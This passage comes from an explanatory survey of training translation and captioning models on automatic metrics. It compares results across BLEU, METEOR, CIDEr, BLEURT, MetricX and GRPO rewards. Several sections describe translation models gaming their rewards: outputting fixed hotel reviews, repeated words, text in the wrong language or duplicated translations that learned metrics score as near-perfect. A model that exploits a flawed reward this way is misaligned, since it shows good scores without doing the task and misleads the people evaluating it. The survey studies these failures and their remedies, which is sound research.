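| Sentence-level BLEU+1 | 31.70 | 26.45 | 94.5% |
| Corpus BLEU | 31.12 | 26.74 | 98.9% |

Each system scores higher on the kind of score it was tuned for, and the length column suggests why. Choosing between them by sentence BLEU alone would have selected the system with the lower reported score.

When the two scores disagree, the developer can change one setting at a time to find the cause. They can start from the average training score, pool the counts, switch to the reported tokenisation and then add the remaining references, all without generating new text. Testing the decoder requires a second set of outputs from beam search. At each step, they can measure the gain over the maximum likelihood model, since smoothing and extra references raise the scores of both models. If the gain shrinks sharply at one step, that setting is the likely cause. If the training score itself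 does not improve on held-out outputs, the problem is overfitting or failed optimisation, and matching the reported score more closely is unlikely to fix it.

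## Training on one metric and testing on another

A developer who trains a model on BLEU usually wants better output in general, and the simplest check is to report a second metric. Saparina and Osokin trained the same word-ordering model three ways, with maximum likelihood, BLEU costs and Kendall-tau costs, and measured both BLEU and Kendall-tau on the test set. The table gives the Kendall-tau distance as a percentage.

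| Test score | Maximum likelihood | BLEU costs | Kendall-tau costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (higher is better) | 53.98 | 55.19 | 50.74 |
| Kendall-tau distance (lower is better) | 15.20 | 15.19 | 14.30 |

Training on either metric gave the best result on that metric but did not improve the other. Training on BLEU raised BLEU by 1.21 points and left the Kendall-tau distance unchanged. Training on Kendall-tau lowered the distance by 0.90 points, or about 0.6 fewer misordered word pairs in a twelve-word sentence, but BLEU fell 3.24 points below maximum likelihood. No model clearly beat maximum likelihood on both metrics.

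Both cost-trained models used the same reference policy, so the difference between them probably comes from the costs.

### Intact runs and correctly ordered pairs

An example with eight tokens, numbered in their correct order, shows how the two scores can come apart.

| Output | Adjacent pairs that match | BLEU | Pairs in the wrong order | Kendall-tau distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 6 7 8 1 2 3 4 | 6 of 7 | 0.691 | 16 of 28 | 0.571 |
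| 2 1 4 3 6 5 8 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 | 4 of 28 | 0.143 |

The first output swaps the two halves of the sequence but keeps the order within each half. Its four n-gram precisions are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5, which gives a BLEU of 0.691. All four tokens from the second half come before all four from the first, so 16 pairs are in the wrong order. In the second output, every token is within one place of its correct position, but no two neighbours match the reference. A model that learns to produce the second kind of output instead of the first reduces the number of wrong pairs from 16 to 4, but its BLEU falls from 0.691 to 0.

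The two metrics can conflict even over a single choice. Suppose the model has wrongly begun with 5. The Kendall-tau distance stays low if the model goes back to 1 at once and writes 5 1 2 3 4 6 7 8, which has only four wrong pairs and a BLEU of 0.517. It would get a higher BLEU by continuing from 5 and writing 5 6 7 8 1 2 3 4.

The shared reference policy may have hidden part of this conflict. When training tries 6 after 5, the policy adds the missing tokens in reference order and produces 5 6 1 2 3 4 7 8. This sequence has a BLEU of 0.467, compared with 0.517 for trying 1, so the BLEU costs also favour going back to 1. They can reflect the benefit of finishing the run only when the model itself completes the sequence and writes 7 and 8 next. With a reference policy designed for BLEU, training might have raised BLEU further and made the Kendall-tau distance worse.

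### Translation and code generation

On their other two tasks, Saparina and Osokin compared training costs based on BLEU with costs based on sMETEOR, their simplified version of METEOR. Both scores rose with either set of costs.

| Test score | Maximum likelihood | BLEU costs | sMETEOR costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: BLEU | 38.71 | 40.52 | 39.86 |
| Translation: METEOR | 36.73 | 37.76 | 37.87 |
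| Code: BLEU | 51.46 | 60.69 | 59.60 |
| Code: METEOR | 70.42 | 75.84 | 76.29 |

Costs that matched the test metric still gave the best result in every row, but by small margins. On METEOR, training with BLEU costs achieved 90% of the gain from sMETEOR costs in translation and 92% in code generation. On BLEU, training with sMETEOR costs achieved 64% of the gain from BLEU costs in translation and 88% in code generation.

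Saparina and Osokin suggest that the choice of costs mattered less here because these tasks are harder than word ordering and many factors affect training. Another likely reason is that the two scores have more in common on these tasks. In word ordering, every output contains the right words, so BLEU's single-word precision is always 1 and only the order can improve. A translation model can also choose better words, and if it learns to write the correct "boat" instead of "house", BLEU and METEOR both go up. Because both scores count matching words, a rise in both is weak evidence of a broader improvement.

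The comparison also seems to change the policy along with the costs. Saparina and Osokin describe using SEARNN's suffix policy for BLEU costs and their own chunk policy for sMETEOR costs, so the small METEOR advantages of sMETEOR costs (0.11 points in translation and 0.45 in code generation) could come from either the costs or the policy. A run with BLEU costs and the chunk policy would separate the two effects.

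### When another score falls below maximum likelihood

Shen and colleagues tried three losses for minimum risk training and measured three scores on their Chinese-English validation set.

| Training | BLEU (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) | NIST (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
| BLEU | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
| TER | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
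| NIST | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

Training on BLEU gave the best BLEU and TER scores and tied for the best NIST score. Training on TER lowered TER by 7.02 points, slightly less than training on BLEU did. It also left BLEU just below the maximum likelihood result and reduced NIST by 27%. Shen and colleagues think training on TER may not have produced the best TER because they trained on sentence-level scores but reported corpus-level ones.

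The settings may also have favoured BLEU, because Shen and colleagues had used BLEU before this comparison to choose the parameter that controls how sharply training favours probable outputs. A fairer test would tune this parameter separately for each loss. Still, BLEU training also lowered TER outside the validation data, by between 6.1 and 8.3 points on the five test sets.

Shorter translations could explain why a model trained on TER improves greatly on TER but not on BLEU. Leaving out doubtful words can reduce the number of edits TER counts. It can also raise BLEU's n-gram precision, but the brevity penalty would cancel that gain. NIST also penalises short outputs. Comparing the lengths of the models' outputs would test this explanation.

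Length may also explain a result from headline generation. Ranzato and colleagues trained MIXER once on ROUGE-2 and once on BLEU.

| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 8.16 | 13.01 |
| MIXER on BLEU | 9.32 | 15.1 |
| MIXER on ROUGE-2 | 5.80 | 16.22 |

Training on BLEU raised ROUGE-2 by about two thirds as much as training on ROUGE-2 did, whereas training on ROUGE-2 cut BLEU by 29%. Adding words to the end of an output never lowers ROUGE-2, because it measures only recall, so training on it doesn't penalize a model for continuing after it has written the likely words. For example, "the old man sold his boat last spring last spring" has a perfect ROUGE-2 of 1 against the reference without the repetition, but a BLEU of 0.760.

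Rennie and colleagues provide the most complete comparison of training and test metrics for a neural model. They used self-critical training to train an image captioning model on each of four metrics, and tested on 5,000 images. Besides BLEU and METEOR, they used CIDEr, which gives more weight to word sequences that are rare across the dataset, and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the output and reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

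| Training | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 28.6 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 90.9 |
| Maximum likelihood, beam search | 29.6 | 25.2 | 52.6 | 94.0 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 24.6 | 53.9 | 94.4 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 25.9 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 97.7 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 106.3 |

On every metric, the model trained on that metric scored highest. These differences are probably not noise, since a similar captioning model trained on CIDEr had standard deviations of 0.3 for CIDEr, 0.1 for ROUGE-L and 0.04 for METEOR across four random seeds.

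Training on CIDEr raised the other three scores by 65% to 78% of the gain from training on each score directly. Training on BLEU also raised the other scores, but by only 23% to 52% of that gain. Training on METEOR lowered the other three scores below their levels under maximum-likelihood training, and CIDEr fell by more than ten points.

Most rows use greedy decoding, and the choice of baseline affects what counts as a gain. Beam search alone raised the maximum likelihood model's METEOR score to 25.2, higher than the greedy results after training on BLEU or ROUGE-L. Changing the decoder therefore improved METEOR more than training on either of those metrics did.

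### A larger grid from statistical translation

Older statistical translation systems allow many more comparisons, because tuning sets only a few weights, one for each component score. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced the standard way to choose the weights for a given metric. If $w$ is the list of weights, $h$ a candidate's component scores and $d$ a direction in which to change the weights, the candidate's total is

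$$(w + \gamma d) \cdot h = w \cdot h + \gamma\, (d \cdot h),$$

which is a straight line in the step size $\gamma$. The highest-scoring candidate changes only where two of these lines cross. A program can therefore find all the crossings, compute the metric once in each interval between them and pick the best interval, without any gradient.

In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) used this method to tune a Chinese-English system with 14 weights and an Arabic-English system with 16. They trained on each of 14 metrics for Chinese and 13 for Arabic, many of them variants of one another, and scored every model on all of them. The table shows some of the Chinese results. WER (word error rate) is like TER but does not allow phrase moves.

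| Tuned on | BLEU | NIST | TER (lower is better) | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.80 | 12.14 | 76.75 | 43.29 |
| NIST | 31.67 | 12.38 | 75.20 | 43.11 |
| TER | 28.81 | 12.73 | 71.33 | 38.65 |
| WER | 29.88 | 12.64 | 71.85 | 39.76 |
| METEOR | 30.04 | 11.53 | 84.74 | 44.68 |
| METEOR, equal weight on precision and recall | 31.98 | 12.44 | 74.94 | 42.75 |

The harm from METEOR training in captioning may come from METEOR's emphasis on recall, although Rennie and colleagues did not test other parameters. Tuning on METEOR's standard parameters, which favour recall, gave the worst TER in the table. When Cer and colleagues gave precision and recall equal weight, TER fell by almost ten points and BLEU rose by about two, to slightly above that of the system tuned on BLEU. In Arabic, the same change raised BLEU from 41.17 to 45.03. Saparina and Osokin also gave precision and recall equal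 weight in translation, and their sMETEOR costs raised BLEU.

Tuning on TER produced the highest NIST score in the Chinese grid but by far the lowest in Shen and colleagues' minimum risk training experiments. Whether gains on one metric carry over to another thus depends on the system as well as the metrics.

A system must also be able to exploit a more refined training metric to benefit from it. Systems tuned on TER, which allows for phrase moves, scored almost the same as those tuned on WER, which does not. Cer and colleagues suggest that their systems could not take advantage of this allowance, perhaps because the reference translations required little reordering.

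Cer and colleagues found that the best model on a given metric was usually not the one tuned on exactly that metric. For example, tuning on a version of BLEU that counts runs of up to three words gave a higher standard BLEU score (32.52) than tuning on standard BLEU (31.80). But across five tuning runs with different random starting points, these two models had standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.29 on standard BLEU, so the gap of 0.72 could easily be chance. Tuning on a refined version of TER was much less stable, with a standard deviation of 2.53 BLEU points.

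Because of overfitting, the training metric that gives the best scores on the tuning data can lose its advantage on new data. On the Chinese tuning data, tuning on runs of up to five words gave the best standard BLEU, but this advantage disappeared on the test data.

### When a different metric gives the better score

Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) found a more consistent exception in *Beyond BLEU*, where they replaced BLEU in minimum risk training with SIM, a measure of similarity in meaning. SIM averages the learned vectors for a sentence's word pieces into a list of 300 numbers, then computes the cosine of the angle between the lists for output and reference. The researchers had trained these vectors on 16.77 million pairs of paraphrases.

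Training on SIM alone encouraged long outputs with repeated words. Penalising only outputs longer than the reference made them too short, so the final training metric, SIMILE, penalises a difference in either direction:

$$\text{SIMILE} = \left(e^{\,1 - \max(|r|,|h|)/\min(|r|,|h|)}\right)^{0.25} \cdot \text{SIM},$$

where $|r|$ and $|h|$ are the lengths of the reference and the output. The test used four languages translated into English.

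| Test score | Maximum likelihood | Trained on BLEU | Trained on SIMILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German: BLEU | 27.52 | 27.92 | 28.56 |
| Czech: BLEU | 17.02 | 17.38 | 17.60 |
| Russian: BLEU | 17.92 | 17.97 | 18.44 |
| Turkish: BLEU | 14.47 | 15.10 | 15.47 |
| German: SIM | 76.19 | 76.28 | 77.52 |
| Czech: SIM | 67.55 | 67.87 | 68.89 |
| Russian: SIM | 69.13 | 69.29 | 70.69 |
| Turkish: SIM | 65.97 | 66.53 | 67.76 |

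Training on SIMILE raised BLEU more than training on BLEU did in all four languages. The average BLEU gain over maximum likelihood was 0.79 points with SIMILE and 0.36 with BLEU. In statistical translation, by contrast, tuning on a metric usually gives the best performance on that metric, a result for which Wieting and colleagues cite Och.

*Beyond BLEU* attributes the result to how much information each score provides about the candidates. Minimum risk training cannot distinguish between candidates with the same score. Among pairs of candidates from German-English lists of eight, 99.0% had different SIMILE scores, but only 85.1% had different BLEU scores. SIMILE also gives credit for synonyms, so the model can improve in small steps that would not raise its BLEU score.

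One of Wieting and colleagues' tests does not fit this explanation well. If BLEU's problem is too few distinct scores, longer candidate lists should narrow the gap between models trained on BLEU and those trained on SIMILE. The researchers expected this, but the SIMILE models improved more as the lists grew, on both scores. The researchers suggest that short lists limit performance under any metric.

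With SIMILE, the models' accuracy rose most for symbols, numbers, nouns and names, and hardly at all for words like "the". This may also help explain how training on SIMILE can raise BLEU, because content words strongly influence the averaged vectors and each correct one adds to the word runs that BLEU counts.

The gains over BLEU training were statistically significant across test sentences, but Wieting and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. They also chose the weight of the likelihood term separately for each reported score. The BLEU and SIM results for one language and training metric may therefore come from different models, so raising both scores at once may be harder than it looks.

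Recent work with a language model points the same way. Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning*, translated software manuals that contain XML markup, the tags that define headings, links and other elements. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on reference translations and then continued with GRPO, using a different reward in each run:

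- Text BLEU ignores the markup.
- XML-Validity checks only whether a program can read the markup.
- XML-Match is 1 if the output has exactly the same structure as the reference and 0 otherwise.
- XML-BLEU compares the text between tags, but gives no credit to a document whose structure does not match.
- TreeSim measures how many edits separate the two structures.
- Node-chrF compares the text of corresponding elements by matching sequences of characters.

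Song and colleagues conclude from an average over eight runs that the best way to improve a metric is to use it as the reward, but their detailed results for structured documents do not support this. The table shows the change from the fine-tuned model, averaged over four translation directions between English and Chinese or Japanese.

| Reward | Text BLEU | XML-Match | XML-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
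| Text BLEU | +0.69 | +0.26 | +0.74 |
| XML-Match | +0.32 | +2.90 | +1.68 |
| XML-BLEU | +0.65 | +2.11 | +1.26 |
| XML-Validity | −0.14 | +0.66 | −0.07 |
| TreeSim | +0.22 | +3.69 | +2.16 |
| Node-chrF | +0.82 | +1.19 | +1.59 |

None of the three scores rose most when it was itself the reward, but the margins are small. Each direction has 190 test documents, and training on TreeSim instead of XML-Match raised the XML-Match score by the equivalent of one or two documents per direction.

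TreeSim may also do well because it gives different scores to wrong outputs that XML-Match scores the same. GRPO compared eight outputs per document. The fine-tuned model already got the structure exactly right for 82% to 85% of documents, so XML-Match will often be 1 for all eight and provide no signal. When all eight are wrong, XML-Match again gives them the same score, whether a tag is misplaced or the document is badly broken.

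### Training on a mixture

A developer who cares about two metrics can train on both. Wieting and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of BLEU and SIMILE, and in all eight comparisons the results fell between those from training on either metric alone. Song and colleagues also got intermediate results when they added two rewards together. Rennie and colleagues tried several mixtures for captioning, but none gave better overall results than CIDEr alone.

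Mixtures look more useful when two scores conflict. Cer and colleagues tuned their Chinese system on BLEU minus TER. Compared with tuning on BLEU alone, this lowered BLEU by 0.38 points and improved TER by 3.78. For Arabic, the mixture improved both, raising BLEU from 46.05 to 46.36 and lowering TER from 45.25 to 43.94. No one seems to have tried this for word ordering, where training on a mixture of BLEU and Kendall-tau might prevent the 3.24-point BLEU loss.

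### How often the matching metric wins

The table shows how often the matching training metric gave the best test score. sMETEOR counts as a match for METEOR, and SIMILE as a match for SIM. The mixtures that Cer and colleagues tested are left out. The last column gives the expected number of wins if every training metric in a grid were equally likely to come first.

| Source | Comparisons | Wins for the matching metric | Expected by chance |
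|---|---|---|---|
| Saparina and Osokin, three tasks | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Ranzato and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rennie and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Shen and colleagues | 3 | 1, and 1 tie | 1 |
| Wieting and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Cer and colleagues | 27 | 9, and 1 tie | 2 |
| Song and colleagues, structured documents | 16 | 1, and 3 ties | 2.3 |

Training on the test metric reliably gives the best score on that metric when the alternatives measure something clearly different, as in word ordering and captioning. It does so less often when the alternatives include closely related metrics. In the grids of Cer and colleagues, the test metric was the best one to train on in only a third of the comparisons, but a metric from the same family (BLEU and NIST, the edit distances, or the versions of METEOR) was best in 23 of 27. With the rewards for structured documents, training on the test metric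 did no better than chance.

Training on one metric can also worsen results on others. Excluding the structured documents, the neural experiments with a maximum likelihood baseline contain 34 results in which a model trained on one metric was tested on another. Seven of these were worse than maximum likelihood with the same decoder: one after training on the Kendall-tau distance, two after TER, one after ROUGE-2 and three after METEOR. None of the 13 results after training on BLEU was worse, although in word ordering the Kendall-tau distance barely changed.

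BLEU may be safer to train on because it penalises several kinds of error. A wrong or surplus word lowers its precisions, a missing word can trigger the brevity penalty, and a local change in order breaks up matching word sequences. The Kendall-tau distance does not measure whether adjacent items stay together, and ROUGE-2 does not penalise surplus words. Training on BLEU can still worsen qualities that BLEU does not measure. When Song and colleagues used text BLEU as the reward in English-Japanese translation, the share of documents with exactly the right structure fell from 84.21% to 82.63%, a loss of three documents.

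Gains from training on other metrics sometimes carried over better than gains from training on BLEU. In captioning, training on CIDEr improved the other scores more than training on BLEU did. In translation, training on SIMILE raised BLEU itself more than training on BLEU did. Tuning the Arabic system on NIST also gave a higher BLEU than tuning on any version of BLEU.

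## Whether human judges and learned metrics confirm the gains

BLEU, METEOR and the Kendall-tau distance all compare an output with a reference, so a model can improve on several of them without readers finding its output any better. A more direct test is to show people translations the model produced before and after training on a metric, without telling them which is which.

### What people thought of BLEU-trained translations

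Shen and colleagues used human judges to check the gains of their Chinese-English models, where minimum risk training on BLEU had raised the score by 5.2 to 7.2 points. Two judges compared translations of 100 source sentences drawn at random from the test sets.

| | BLEU-trained better | Equal | Maximum likelihood better |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| Second judge | 53% | 22% | 25% |

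Leaving out ties, both judges chose the BLEU-trained model about 70% of the time, which would rarely happen by chance with this many sentences. One published example lists the members of a US delegation, including two Senate policy assistants. The maximum likelihood model translated them as "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", while the BLEU-trained model wrote "two senate foreign policy assistants". Here the higher score came with a more accurate translation, but the gain was unusually large and the baseline was weak.

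*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports a less encouraging result for a much smaller gain. Refining the English-French models with reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of an eight-model ensemble by 0.81 points, but it barely improved raters' impression of quality when they scored translations of 500 sentences side by side. Google's researchers suggest that 500 examples may be too few, that the gain may be too small for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match what raters value.

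A rough calculation supports the first two explanations. In the Chinese-English test, an average gain of 6.4 BLEU points came with a 30-percentage-point lead in the judges' preferences. If the lead scales with the BLEU gain, a gain of 0.81 would produce a lead of about 4 percentage points. With 500 sentences and the same share of ties, the standard error of that lead is also about 4 percentage points, so Google's test could easily have missed a real improvement of this size.

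*Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) provides stronger evidence against BLEU as a target. The researchers tuned one English-German system twice, first to maximize BLEU against ordinary references and then to maximize it against human paraphrases of those references. The first version scored 45.0 BLEU against ordinary references and the second scored 39.8, but the second did better in a human evaluation of 1,000 sentences. Both versions were tuned for BLEU, so the difference must come from the references. The researchers attribute it to ordinary references leading BLEU to reward spurious features of translated text.

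BLEU can also misjudge systems that were not trained on it. Back-translation creates more training data by machine-translating real text in the target language back into the source language. According to *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019), systems that used it on a large scale came first in the human evaluation at WMT, an annual translation competition, in 2018 and 2019, but ranked only sixth and eighth in BLEU.

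### When a learned metric is the target

Learned metrics may be better training targets because they are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. One of them, BLEURT, compares an output with its reference and can score a good paraphrase highly where BLEU would penalise it. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) compared training on BLEURT with training on sentence-level BLEU. The table shows the results for translation into English from the three languages in the human evaluation.

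| Training | German: BLEU | German: BLEURT | Russian: BLEU | Russian: BLEURT | Japanese: BLEU | Japanese: BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.21 | 0.167 | 34.20 | 0.086 | 28.81 | 0.154 |
| BLEU | 30.98 | 0.164 | 35.11 | 0.094 | 28.92 | 0.174 |
| BLEURT | 28.94 | 0.195 | 33.07 | 0.155 | 20.75 | 0.202 |

Training on BLEURT lowered BLEU in all three languages, by eight points in Japanese. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared pairs of models, with 50 tasks for each pair and language and three workers on each task. They found that the BLEURT-trained models left out less of the meaning. Adequacy improved unevenly, and fluency did not improve significantly. A fall in BLEU therefore doesn't prove that translations got worse, although 50 tasks are too few to detect anything but large differences.

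Developers train learned metrics on ratings of ordinary translations and test them on similar ones. A metric may therefore be accurate on such outputs but badly wrong about kinds of text absent from its training data. Optimising a model against the metric can lead the model to produce exactly those kinds of text, though this experiment did not expose that weakness.

Suppose one output in 1,000 is a bad translation that the metric rates as perfect. In a random test sample, such outputs barely reduce the metric's agreement with human judges. But in training, a batch of 1,000 outputs contains one on average, and its high score makes it more likely in the next batch. GRPO increases this risk because it standardises the scores, which can turn a small error in the metric into a large advantage.

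BLEU is less open to this particular failure, because a text on an unrelated subject shares almost no runs of words with the reference.

### Universal translations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used minimum risk training to expose such errors. They first trained models with maximum likelihood to translate between English and German, Chinese or Finnish, in both directions, then continued training on one metric at a time.

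An English-German model trained on BLEURT produced hotel reviews instead of translations. Its most frequent output praises a hotel's location and staff in clumsy German that includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit". The model produced this text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version that differs by one capital letter for another 386.

BLEURT rates this text highly whatever the reference is, scoring it 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Because BLEURT does not receive the source sentence, it can only detect that the text is irrelevant by comparing it with the reference, and it fails to do so.

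The table shows how several metrics changed when an English-German translation model was trained on one of them. BERTScore compares outputs and references using word vectors from a language model. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text. UniTE is a learned metric like COMET. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

| Training metric | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
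|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −79.8% | −574% |
| BLEURT | −100% | +15.0% | −435% |
| COMET | −14.8% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, with reference only | −31.7% | −0.4% | +2.7% |

BARTScore had a different weakness. After training on it, a German-English model translated many sentences as repetitions of "Mallorca!". Yan and colleagues suggest that a metric based on probability favours text that is easy to generate, such as repetition. They also tried a variant that measures how probable the reference is given the output, but the model could then add a certain suffix to a correct translation without lowering its score.

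They think the hotel reviews probably result from the training data of both models, though they did not confirm this by experiment. The English-German training data contains many similar reviews, so a translation model can easily produce one. BLEURT's training data comes partly from translation corpora and includes a lot of synthetic text, which may have taught it to score such sentences too generously.

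The failure also depended on the target language. In all three directions into English, training on BLEURT also raised COMET and UniTE scores. The severe collapses occurred when translating from English into German and Chinese, so a developer who tested the metric only on translation into English would have missed them.

The usual way of choosing a final model would not have helped either. Yan and colleagues kept the version that scored highest on the training metric. When they trained on BLEURT for English-German translation, that version, reached after 5,750 steps, had collapsed. Earlier in the same run, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE had all risen, while BLEU and BERTScore had fallen. Monitoring a different kind of metric would have revealed the problem, and stopping early would have avoided the worst of it.

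### Failures with newer metrics and language models

Large language models trained on more recent metrics fail in similar ways. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason before they translate. When COMET or CometKiwi was the only reward, the reward rose while BLEU fell rapidly. They attribute the drop to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. Some of it might reflect acceptable rewording, as with the BLEURT-trained models that left out less meaning, but copied source words are usually errors.

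Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, documented failures in MetricX, a learned metric from Google that scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). MetricX can work with or without a reference translation, and they used it without one because they wanted to train models for languages with few references. The table gives its scores for four faulty outputs when the task was to translate a sentence about gymnastics into Chinese.

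| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| A translation into Korean | −2.36 |
| A paraphrase in English, the source language | −3.08 |
| The same Chinese translation written twice | −2.91 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause about training without safety worries | −2.05 |

All four scores are close to perfect. The first error scores well because the metric receives the source and the output but no instruction about the target language. Repeating the translation works because MetricX learned from inputs both with and without references, joined into a single text. The second copy sits where a reference would be and matches the first exactly. In a preliminary experiment, a model with half a billion parameters learned to do this every time, but the larger models that Liu and colleagues trained did not.

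LLaMAX, a model with 8 billion parameters, failed in another way. The share of its outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.7% before training on MetricX to 92.4% afterwards.

A reward model can also become unreliable because the translation model changes during training. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's English translations of Chinese video subtitles from those of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. It was 99.5% accurate, but only on the kind of output Qwen produced before reinforcement learning. When Qwen was then trained on this reward, it began adding text that had no counterpart in the source. The reward kept rising, but Qwen's translations, as judged by GPT-4o, first approached the quality of GPT-4o's own and then fell behind again.

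Adding a second reward can give a model a new way to score well without doing the task. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) sought accurate translations in easy Japanese, so it added BLEURT to jReadability, a score for how easy a Japanese text is to read. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to write simple English instead. One such output scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation of the same passage scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. The English text's lower BLEURT score was far too small a penalty to offset its higher readability score.

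### Remedies, and who checked them

Each of these groups found a way to prevent or reduce the failure, but human judges compared a repaired model's translations with another model's in only one case.

| Remedy | Source | Main evidence | Part played by human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a likelihood loss or a second metric | Yan and colleagues | Other automatic metrics | None |
| Add BLEU to COMET | Ye and colleagues | BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi | An expert commented on the reasoning in ten examples |
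| Retrain the reward model | Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, CometKiwi and BLEU | Three people checked GPT-4o's scoring |
| Rescale each reward | Ichihara and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | None |
| Check language and word alignment | Liu and colleagues | Automatic metrics and Gemini | Compared the final model with the original |

Yan and colleagues stopped the collapse by training on BLEURT together with the likelihood loss, which they gave a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. BLEU and BERTScore then stayed stable, and the learned metrics rose. Combining BLEURT with COMET also worked, and raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%. The model again produced a different output for practically every test sentence, whereas with BLEURT alone its outputs had been only as varied as a set of about 96 equally common sentences.

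This evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of metrics. COMET was part of the reward, and UniTE is built on the same pretrained language model as COMET, so the two may share errors. Yan and colleagues warn that their approach cannot detect a defect that all the metrics share.

Ye and colleagues face the same difficulty, because their main measure of quality is the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, the first two of which were in the reward. Both of those scores rose together during training. An expert who teaches translation studies found that the model handled complex sentences and specialist terms well but was less reliable at keeping terms consistent across sentences. A reward that scores one sentence at a time gives little incentive for that consistency. The expert also found that the model had less control over tone and idiom than a human translator.

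**Retrained reward models.** Li and colleagues alternated between training the reward model to distinguish the strong translations from Qwen's latest ones and training Qwen on the updated reward. They kept some outputs from earlier rounds so that the reward model would still recognise old mistakes. The table shows the results for subtitles, with GPT-4o's scores on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Model | GPT-4o | CometKiwi |
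|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Supervised training on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| First round | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| Second round | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| Third round | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The second round beat supervised training on both measures. In the third, the GPT-4o score fell while the CometKiwi score rose slightly, so the two scores supported different decisions about whether to continue. For news and other general text, Li and colleagues had the reward model predict BLEU as well. In English-Chinese translation, three rounds of this raised BLEU from 30.14 to 39.39 and CometKiwi from 71.91 to 72.60.

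GPT-4o is not an independent judge of the subtitles, because it generated the translations used as training targets and received them again as references when it scored the results. It may therefore have given higher scores to outputs that resembled its own. The three human raters gave similar average scores, which is some reassurance, but Li and colleagues used those ratings only to justify relying on GPT-4o.

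**Rescaled objectives.** GRPO adds up the rewards before it standardises them, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. If one reward has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Ichihara and colleagues standardise each reward separately and then add the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})},$$

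where $r_{k,i}$ is the score of output $i$ on reward $k$, $K$ is the number of rewards and $G$ the number of outputs per prompt. Both correlations in the example then become 0.71.

In English-Japanese translation with the Llama model, GPT-4o-mini judged the output better than the original model's 68.8% of the time after training with the rescaled version of GRPO, but only 35.6% of the time after training with ordinary GRPO. In a similar English-Chinese experiment, ordinary GRPO raised the share of outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, while the rescaled version lowered it to 5.6%.

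A simpler fix achieved much the same result. When Ichihara and colleagues added a heavy penalty for outputs in the wrong language, such outputs made up only 1.2% of ordinary GRPO's total, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time. Also rescaling the rewards raised this to 74.0%. Rescaling stops one reward from dominating another, but it cannot correct a reward that is itself wrong, such as a high BLEURT score for a hotel review. Ichihara and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

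**Checks for known failures.** Liu and colleagues gave every output in the wrong language the worst possible score, −25, and added a word-alignment score to MetricX for the rest. The alignment score uses word vectors to match words in the source and the output, and it falls if the output omits or adds words. The table shows the effect of each part on LLaMAX. The last two columns give averages for translation out of seven languages. spBLEU is BLEU with a fixed multilingual tokeniser, and xCOMET is a learned metric that here gives the lowest score to text in the wrong language.

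| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The reference translations averaged 62.0 tokens. With the language check alone, the model's translations were still far too long. This version had a lower spBLEU than the original model but the highest xCOMET in the table, so a developer who trusted xCOMET would have chosen it over the version with more suitable output length. Liu and colleagues relied on spBLEU to set the weight of the alignment score because they suspected that training on one learned metric would inflate others.

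They then asked people to compare the final model with the original LLaMAX, with the two translations in random order.
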